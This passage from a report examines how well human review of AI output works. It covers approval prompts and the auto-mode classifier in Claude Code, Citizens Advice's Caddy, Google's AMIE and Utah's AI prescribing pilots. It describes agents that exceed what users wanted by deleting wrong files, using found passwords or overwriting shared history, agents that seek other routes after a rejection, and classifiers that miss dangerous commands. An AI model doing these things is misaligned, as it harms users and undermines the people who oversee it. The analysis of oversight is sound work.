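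Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules allowed practically any command. At some point, 62% had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where the approval rate doesn't apply because users have no prompts to approve.

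Users who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention. In an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reported by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and intervening when it goes wrong. This works for mistakes that take several steps to develop, but an irreversible command may finish before the user can interrupt it.

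### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 meant something like deleting records from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

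This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because the users had real projects to lose. But nobody assigned them to a mode. Anthropic's guide recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so people who follow it will use manual mode more often when a mistake could do serious damage. If auto mode sessions run longer, they contain more actions that could go wrong, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

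The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each did serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Without knowing how many sessions of each kind there were and how often the systems flagged them, an outsider can't turn these percentages into a rate of harm. Like the classifier, the grader was a model, and it may have missed some of the same dangerous actions, which would make auto mode look safer than it is.

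The flagged sessions are therefore consistent with the experiment but add only modest support. At a minimum, they show that manual approval can fail to prevent serious harm in real work as well as in tests.

### When the classifier misjudges what the user wanted

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives an earlier and higher miss rate. The classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases the company had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, such as by deleting the wrong files or using a password it happened to find. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the 11% in the August experiment.

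Many of these cases are in the sample because an employee denied the action, so denied actions can serve as test cases later. The sample can't show how often people catch harmful actions, because it leaves out any that nobody ever noticed.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first filter missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Adding it cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. On 10,000 harmless actions, that would reduce needless interruptions from 850 to 40. Anthropic judged this reduction worth the extra misses.

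In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a loosely related instruction as the user's consent. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, or proposed set of changes to a project) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Here the user has knowledge that the classifier lacks, because she knows what she meant. The August experiment hardly tested that knowledge. Participants had to recognise a clearly dangerous command, which depends on technical skill and attention, so their low catch rate may not apply to a plain question such as "This will overwrite the version your colleagues are using. Did you want that?"

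In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims to have dealt with them. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. In the cost calculation, this lowers the average harm of an error without changing the catch rate, so it helps even when both the person and the classifier fail.

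Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to *production infrastructure*, the live systems that customers depend on. In March it said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such changes. Some customers already take similar precautions. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each step by hand when the agent can change live systems. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both examples come from Anthropic's marketing, so they don't show that these precautions work.

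The advice to return the most dangerous work to human reviewers seems at first to conflict with the experiment, in which reviewers caught 13.6%. It makes sense only if people review such work far more carefully than the testers did. In Claude Code, switching to manual mode also removes the classifier, so for the switch to improve safety on commands like those in the experiment, the programmer would have to catch more than 89% of them by herself. She can avoid the choice for most actions by staying in auto mode and writing a rule that makes Claude Code ask before a few specific ones, such as publishing the charity's website.

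### What independent studies add

Surveys give some reason to doubt that programmers reserve close review for dangerous actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

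Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote were about as likely as the rest to often approve some actions without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could be due to chance). Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), perhaps because they used agents in ways the survey didn't capture. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

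Developers who examined a *diff*, a line-by-line display of changes, were more careful about several kinds of risky action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The survey can't establish that diffs made the developers more careful, since careful people may look at more diffs.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 practitioners described how they handle permission requests and could choose more than one answer. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. A third said they had become less careful over time. The practitioners were reporting on their own attention, and some were recruited through social media and personal contacts. The testers' results suggest that people who read requests "carefully"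 may catch less than they think.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured people's decisions directly in an experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in software, a group much closer to the charity's users. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

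| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model first, then the user for whatever it passed on | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The user's own standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

People did much better here than in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the money or recipient involved, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested. Many of the unrequested actions were mild or even helpful. For example, nearly everyone who approved each action separately allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which few would consider a failure of oversight. Because the assistant was simulated, participants also had no money or privacy at stake.

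The model that screened actions passed all seven unrequested ones to the user, so a person approved every unrequested action that went ahead in that group. The model removed eight of the 18 prompts, all routine, but people still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. The groups were too small for that difference to mean much, but there is no sign that seeing fewer prompts made people more discerning. Fatigue may matter more over a working day than in a session of about 11 minutes.

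Standing rules were disappointing for a different reason. Participants could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about unrequested actions, they approved two thirds of them. Participants had approved 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules. Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but only postpones the decision. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control.

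### Plans instead of single steps

Claude Code can also work in plan mode, where it studies a project and proposes an approach before changing anything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions, and interprets this as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

A simpler possible explanation is that a plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because she dislikes one of them. If she had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, she would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps. She could also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't prove that people catch more dangers in plans, and no study described here has tested this by planting a harmful step in a plan.

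Developers' reasons for interrupting agents are a better argument for asking users to approve plans. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. A user can often see a misunderstanding in a plan, but the commands that follow from it may each look sensible. Rejecting a plan also tells the agent to change its approach, whereas an agent whose command is rejected may just look for another way to do the same thing. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to refuse an action and to refuse the whole approach.

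But people can defer to an agent on large decisions too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour on a question of judgement, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Following the agent is not necessarily a mistake when several answers are reasonable, but the result suggests that an expert who approves a plan may be accepting the agent's preference while believing it is her own.

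A plan also can't settle everything in advance, because the agent may hit an error halfway through and improvise a step that nobody approved. A single approval at the end would come too late to prevent this. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end. Similarly, 65% of Wu's respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when their instructions were ambiguous.

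For the charity's benefits agent, this evidence is a reason not to prompt the user at every box on the housing application. She could approve the plan at the start ("I'll fill in the form using your March payslip and show it to you before I send it"), an automated check could stop steps outside that plan, and the agent could ask her again immediately before submission. That last prompt should list her monthly income and all her jobs, because she can correct those facts and the submission may be hard to undo. She would then make two decisions instead of perhaps 40. The evidence suggests this would spare her a lot of clicking, but the charity would have to test whether she would catch more errors by deliberately putting a wrong figure in the form.

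## Services in which staff approve each answer before it is sent

In an advice service or a clinic, a staff member who knows the field approves each answer for somebody else who is waiting for it, whereas the user of an AI agent approves actions on her own behalf. Evidence from services with staff review is more limited than evidence from experiments, and much of it comes from the organisations that built the tools.

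### Caddy: a supervisor approves the draft while the client waits

Citizens Advice is a network of independent charities in England and Wales that advises people on benefits, debt, housing and other problems, so its work resembles that of the invented charity. Its offices in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built an assistant called Caddy and developed it further with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. Previously, a trainee adviser with a difficult case would message a supervisor. As demand grew, the supervisors could not keep up, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, which describes how Caddy changed the process:

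1. A client explains a problem to an adviser.
2. The adviser types a question to Caddy in the office's chat software.
3. Caddy searches two approved sources, the government's website GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own reference material, and a language model drafts an answer with links.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, writes any edits in a box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
5. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer with the supervisor's additions.
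6. The adviser explains it to the client.

If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The client never sees the draft.

The model's answer passes through two people, a supervisor and an adviser, before it reaches the client. The supervisor knows the rules but learns about the client only from what the adviser typed. If the adviser types that the client earns £1,500 a month when that figure comes from a payslip covering four weeks, the supervisor may approve an answer that fits the typed question but is wrong for the client. The adviser could still correct the mistake, because the client is on the line, but a trainee may not know that the pay period matters.

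The supervisor's approval also has a legal purpose. Organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice in the UK. In *Building Caddy*, published by the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations in March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explained that Caddy meets this requirement because it does not advise anyone directly. A supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation approves each response.

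### What the Caddy trial measured

The main results come from a randomised trial and cover more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. Andreas Varotsis of the Incubator gave the figures in a blog post, reported in UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*:

- 80% of the drafts were good enough to go to advisers without revision.
- Answers usually came back within four minutes.
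- Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice.
- They were one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

A supervisor's approval shows only that the supervisor found nothing that had to change, so the first figure does not establish Stanford Justice Innovation's conclusion that Caddy was correct eight times out of ten. Suppose supervisors revise 200 of 1,000 drafts, 100 to correct errors and 100 to improve the wording. If they catch 90% of errors, they miss about 11, and 1.4% of the 800 approved drafts are wrong. If they catch only a third, as the physicians did with faulty replies to patients, they miss 200, and a quarter of the approved drafts are wrong. The approval rate is 80% in both cases. To tell them apart, the Incubator would need to have specialists recheck a random sample of approved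 answers, or plant errors in drafts and see how many the supervisors catch.

*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt-advice charity Money Advice Trust, describes advisers' tests of a tool that drafts the letter a client receives after a conversation. Of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed only small edits. These figures also depend on the reviewers' own judgement, but an adviser who took part in the conversation is better placed than Caddy's supervisors to spot a wrong fact in the letter.

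The figures on confidence and resolution are ratios, so a doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%. They also come from advisers' own reports. According to *Caddy*, the government's page about the project, advisers were 1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues, which is a stronger claim than those reports can support. The physicians who overlooked planted errors in draft replies were also confident. A trial in the United States of a chatbot that helps caseworkers with benefits rules measured accuracy, which is a better measure. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases.

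Even with a perfect measure of accuracy, the trial could not have shown what Caddy's supervisors contribute, because it compared advisers who had Caddy with advisers who did not. Any difference between the groups combines the effects of the draft, the links and the supervisor's check. Isolating the effect of the check would require a third group of advisers who receive the drafts unreviewed. If their answers were as accurate as those of advisers who receive reviewed drafts, the supervisors would be adding only delay and a formal approval.

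Reports measure the time saved in two ways. Stanford Justice Innovation gives the time to answer an adviser's question, which fell from ten minutes to four. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News story, gives the average length of a phone call, which fell from eight minutes to four. The two figures probably cover different calls, because a call in which the adviser waits four minutes for an answer must last longer than four minutes.

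### Whether a supervisor still sees every answer

In early 2025, Citizens Advice required a supervisor to review every response, but it was already planning exceptions. Some advisers had asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team was considering this for experienced staff. The team also wanted to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without a new review, and that might one day supply answers to a public chatbot.

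The rule appears to have changed since then. According to the government's older page, advisers and supervisors always review Caddy's output. The Incubator's newer page, *Building better frontline services*, which was online in September 2026, describes selective review, in which Caddy "routes responses for human checks when needed". The page does not explain what triggers a check, so an outsider can't judge whether a confidently wrong answer would get one. More than 40 local offices now use Caddy and over 70 are waiting for it. The newer page still cites the trial results, but they come from the version in which a supervisor checked everything.

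Caddy's answers still reach clients through an adviser, but this may not satisfy the model supplier's rules. Caddy ran on Anthropic's Claude in March 2025. If it still does, Anthropic's requirement of a qualified reviewer probably applies. An experienced adviser would probably qualify, but a trainee might not.

### Medical advice held back until a physician approves it

Caddy's supervisor has to keep pace with a phone call. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical system from Google that removes this pressure by separating the conversation from the advice. A version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE interviews the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message if necessary.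 At the end, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient containing the likely diagnosis and next steps.

A physician opens the case later. The screen shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician has reviewed the case.

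The researchers tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers could not give advice, and they wrote the same kind of note. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview, and another group of physicians rated the results.

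| Who interviewed the patient and wrote the draft | Messages the reviewing physician agreed to send | Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by AI | Scenarios in which the reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 93.3% | 81.7% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 93.3% | 63.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career physicians | 80.0% | 53.3% | 20.0% |

The first two rows again show that an approval rate is a poor measure of quality. Reviewers approved the same share of messages from AMIE as from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although AMIE's leading diagnosis was right much more often.

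Unlike the Caddy trial, this study compared the drafts before and after review, which gives some idea of what the reviewer's edits contributed. The edits improved the diagnoses in four of AMIE's 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Editing brought no statistically significant improvement in the quality of diagnoses or treatment plans. The residual-error formula predicts this result when drafts are good, because the reviewer has few errors to correct and many chances to introduce new ones.

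Part of the damage may reflect the raters' preference for fuller notes, since reviewers often shortened AMIE's, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis. Both AMIE's notes and those written by people sometimes contained details that did not match the conversation, and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected these. They don't report what share of these errors reviewers caught, but the result is plausible because the conversation was on the same screen. Judging whether a treatment plan is complete is harder, and the independent raters considered only half of the reviewers' final decisions on AMIE's cases appropriate.

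The comparison is probably unfair to the human interviewers. They had no training in text consultations or in withholding advice, and the early-career physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think. The researchers warn that the study likely underestimates clinicians. Some reviewers also wanted to contact the patient directly, which is one of the main advantages of a human reviewer, but the screen did not allow it.

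### A trial with real patients

A later version of AMIE was tested in a working clinic with a different safeguard. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE told them about possible diagnoses during the chat, without waiting for approval. A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing and could interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

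The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they commented to three patients, once to ask a question that would rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases where the patient later saw a clinician. Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and better value.

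The clinician at the appointment was meant to read the conversation or a summary beforehand. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned after these appointments, the clinician reported not having had a chance to read either. Holding the advice until somebody approves it would keep unopened cases in the queue, but a hurried physician could still approve a message without reading it.

The study had no comparison group without AMIE, and it excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Its results support cautious further trials, but it didn't test delayed release. Vedadi and colleagues mention one commercial service, K Health, that works roughly that way. Its chatbot interviews the patient and suggests treatments, but a clinician must review the case before the patient receives a prescription.

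### Loosening review in stages

Organisations that review every answer eventually want to review fewer, and Utah is testing a formal procedure for doing so. Since 5 October 2026, the startup Nolla Health has been allowed to issue acne prescriptions there without a doctor writing them. A patient scans her face with an app and fills in her medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If patients are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne, fixed rules that the state calls hard stops either block them or refer them to a physician.

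HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages:

| Patients | When a physician checks the prescription | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before it goes out | The physician can stop it |
| Next 400 | Afterwards, in a weekly review | The patient may already be using the medicine |
| All later patients | Afterwards, in a monthly check of at least 10% | Most errors go unseen unless something else brings them to light |

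Review in the second stage no longer prevents mistakes, but it still provides a physician's judgment of every case. That is reasonable when a week's delay does little harm. Nolla's chief executive argues that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. The delay would be much worse for a drug that can do lasting damage within days.

The third stage also loses most of the information. Suppose the app issues 300 prescriptions a month, and a software update causes errors in 2% of them, or six. A sample of 30 has a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. If the physician recognises only a third of the errors in the sample, the chance of noticing the problem that month falls to 18%.

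According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To move to the second stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, and no missed hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". That is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients. The company must report a severe injury or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. This provision matters as much as the stages, which on their own only loosen review.

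An earlier Utah pilot shows why agreement is difficult to use as the test. Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and in the first stage a physician reviews each renewal. The physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the request. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either physician counts, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports. If Utah applied the 95% threshold from the acne pilot, the AI would pass only if the second physician's approvals were included.

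Utah also changed the conditions under which Doctronic can advance to the next stage. Originally, the company could advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 within each group of medications, and the state's approval. Under the old rule, hundreds of easy renewals of one drug could have qualified Doctronic to renew another without review, even if physicians had seen few renewals of that second drug.

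### What no errors in 100 cases establishes

Suppose the physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If the true error rate is *p* and each case is independent, the chance of 100 cases without an error is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 2.95% and smaller when p is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. The *rule of three* approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 0.6% for 500 cases without an error.

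A run without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is very low. A system that gets 1% of its prescriptions wrong has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a severe reaction, there would probably be no such reactions among the first 100 patients.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a third, a run of 100 answers with no noticed errors is compatible with a true error rate of almost 9%. If a second physician also reviews each answer and each independently catches a third of the errors, the bound falls to about 5%, but it is higher if they tend to overlook the same errors.

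The bound applies only to cases like those reviewed. If ten of the 100 patients have a skin condition that is easy to mistake for acne, the upper bound for that group is 26% even if all ten decisions are correct. The bound also applies only to the system that handled those cases. In the Boston clinic, the researchers switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations. The upper bound on the rate at which a supervisor would need to step in is about 3% for all 100 conversations, but nearly 6% for either model alone.

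A record with no disagreements may even be a bad sign. Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of its internal tests. If physicians also disagreed with 4% of live prescriptions, the chance of no disagreements in 100 would be under 2%. Such a result could mean that the live cases were easier than the test cases or that the reviewers had stopped looking closely. Planting errors in the prescriptions they review would help to show which explanation is right.

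The charity could relax its review one type of letter at a time. It might start with letters for users who have one job and are paid once a calendar month, and keep reviewing every letter for users paid every four weeks. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the simpler letters are wrong, it would need 299 in a row without an error, or about 900 in a row without a noticed error if its advisers catch only a third of errors. But if its model is Claude, Anthropic's policy would very probably still require an adviser to approve each of these letters, however good the model's record became.

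## What checking costs in time, labour and delay

If the charity has to keep approving every letter, it must pay for the advisers' time. Users must also wait, including the great majority whose answer was right from the start. Hospitals have some of the best records of how long such review takes. Since 2023, some have used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and their record systems log when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it.

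Most of these studies compare clinicians who are given drafts with clinicians who write every reply themselves. They show whether drafting and checking together take less time than writing replies from scratch, but not how long checking takes alone.

### The first hospital deployments

In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. Clinicians could start from the AI draft or from a blank reply, and on average they chose the draft 20% of the time. Reading and answering a message took 260 seconds on average before the trial and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after, the average mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100.

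*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study at UC San Diego with a stronger design, in which 52 volunteer physicians were randomly assigned to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians worked without drafts. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), or five to six seconds on a typical message. Writing time did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer.

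One of the study's examples shows why a draft may save so little. A patient wrote about knee and elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the sentence about the knee but rewrote the rest because she wanted to examine the elbow before exposing the patient to X-rays. Although the draft included the pleasantries, she still had to make the medical decision.

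Two other early deployments recorded how often staff used the drafts, but not how long staff took. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 27 physicians in Wisconsin used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. They sent only 202 of those, about 15%, almost unchanged. After the researchers improved the model's instructions halfway through, physicians gave fewer drafts a thumbs down but did not use more drafts. Use rose to 35.8% only after 17 nurses joined and staff received more training.

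Staff in nine Colorado clinics used 12% of 21,323 AI-drafted replies to patient messages (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*). Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and advanced practitioners. Nine of the nurses said they could deal with more messages without forwarding them. That would save physicians time, but the saving would not appear in a log of how long nurses spend on each reply.

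### Why people can feel relieved without saving time

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes just as long. One clinician in their study said the draft helped with "translation", meaning turning medical knowledge into language for patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a live trial by Yan and colleagues (2024). In that trial, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought drafts could reduce their mental effort, but only 41% thought drafts could save them time on messages.

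The drop in workload at Stanford is hard to attribute to the drafts alone. Clinicians there used an average of 8.6 drafts each in five weeks, or fewer than two a week. The study had no control group, and it lists novelty and the knowledge of being observed as possible reasons for the improved scores.

Clinicians' relief could also come from checking less. The oncologists who edited GPT-4's drafts kept most of the text, and the physicians in Biro's experiment missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Researchers didn't plant errors in any of these early deployments, so the logged times reflect whatever checking clinicians chose to do. In five or six extra seconds, a clinician can skim a draft but can hardly compare its facts with a patient's record, so a check that reliably caught errors would probably take longer.

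### Later results from live systems

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 messages that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent in 2024. Clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of replies, but they discarded nearly all of it in more than half of those replies.

| How the clinician replied | Time before starting the reply | Writing time | Total time |
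|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping at least a tenth of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping less than a tenth | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

These are medians, so the first two columns don't add up to the third. When clinicians kept a reasonable part of the draft, they wrote faster but spent longer reading, and the total time hardly changed. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34, which is a benefit if patients value the extra detail but otherwise just gives them more to read.

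In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they saw over ten months. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. Saving 24 seconds on about a fifth of replies averages less than five seconds per reply. That saving disappears if staff spend about six seconds looking at each draft they don't use. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered.

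In a larger pilot, the benefit varied by job. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports that 323 staff in 13 specialties saved an average of 13 seconds per message when they used a draft, with support staff saving 23 seconds and clinicians three. In all these comparisons of used and unused drafts, staff chose when to use one, so some of the saving may come from their using drafts for easier messages.

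*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the live results above come from GPT-4, and newer drafts need less editing. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, clinicians rated the editing effort at about 1.4 out of 4 for the newer systems and 2.4 for Epic's drafts. Better drafts should reduce writing time, but a clinician still has to read them and check the facts.

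AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's notes, have a clearer effect on time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes Rotenstein and colleagues' 2026 study of 8,581 clinicians, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent about 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. One likely reason is that the doctor was in the room and can check much of the note from memory.

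### What the Dartmouth study measured

The largest collection of messages comes from *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 146,000 pairs of patient messages and clinician replies from a rural health system. The study did not observe anyone editing a draft. It set aside about 144,000 pairs for training models and scored drafts for 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic.

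The researchers estimated how much editing each AI draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written without using the draft. A *judge model*, an AI model trained for this comparison, searched the draft for each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences it didn't find counted as additions the clinician would have to make, and draft sentences with no match in the reply counted as deletions.

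Dartmouth's article *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* says the study covered a portal that uses AI to draft replies. But according to the study's paper, the hospital network did not allow the researchers' models to be used on live messages, and the article leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26%. Their score is:

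2m / (d + r)

Here d is the number of sentences in the draft, r the number in the clinician's reply and m the number that match. This is the reduction in edits compared with a draft of the same length that contains nothing usable, not compared with a blank page.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of its draft matched the reply. At those rates, a clinician who wants to send ten sentences receives a draft of about 21. She keeps four, deletes 17 and writes six. Because the draft saves her from writing only four sentences, it saves time only if she can read and delete a sentence in less than about a quarter of the time she needs to write one.

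Real clinicians would probably edit less than this, because the method assumes they insist on the reply they would have written. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 24%, almost the same as the best models. A low score can therefore reflect a difference in style or judgement between two good replies. The study shows that drafts differ from what clinicians write, but it can't show how many minutes clinicians would spend on the drafts.

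It also reports that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, whereas the smaller models did so in only 2% when the researchers gave them minimal guidance. A reviewer may therefore have to add missing questions. The charity's adviser has the same problem with a draft that never asks about other jobs. She must think of the question herself, which takes longer than correcting a sentence.

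### Four kinds of cost

Of the burdens of checking, researchers have measured reviewer time best. An organisation spends this time on every output a person reads, whether or not the output contains an error.

Checking makes users wait even when their answer was already right. The logs at Stanford, San Diego and the Dutch hospital start when a clinician opens a message, so they leave out any hours it spent unopened. Guo and colleagues note that patients complain about late replies, and that one hospital shortened its response times by using software to route messages. Neither finding measures the delay that a check adds. Caddy's four-minute answers show that the wait can be short when a supervisor is available. If the charity's letters each take 20 minutes to get through the queue, the 960 users with correct answers wait a total of 320 hours a day. The delay matters more to users who are actively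 waiting for a reply than to those who are asleep.

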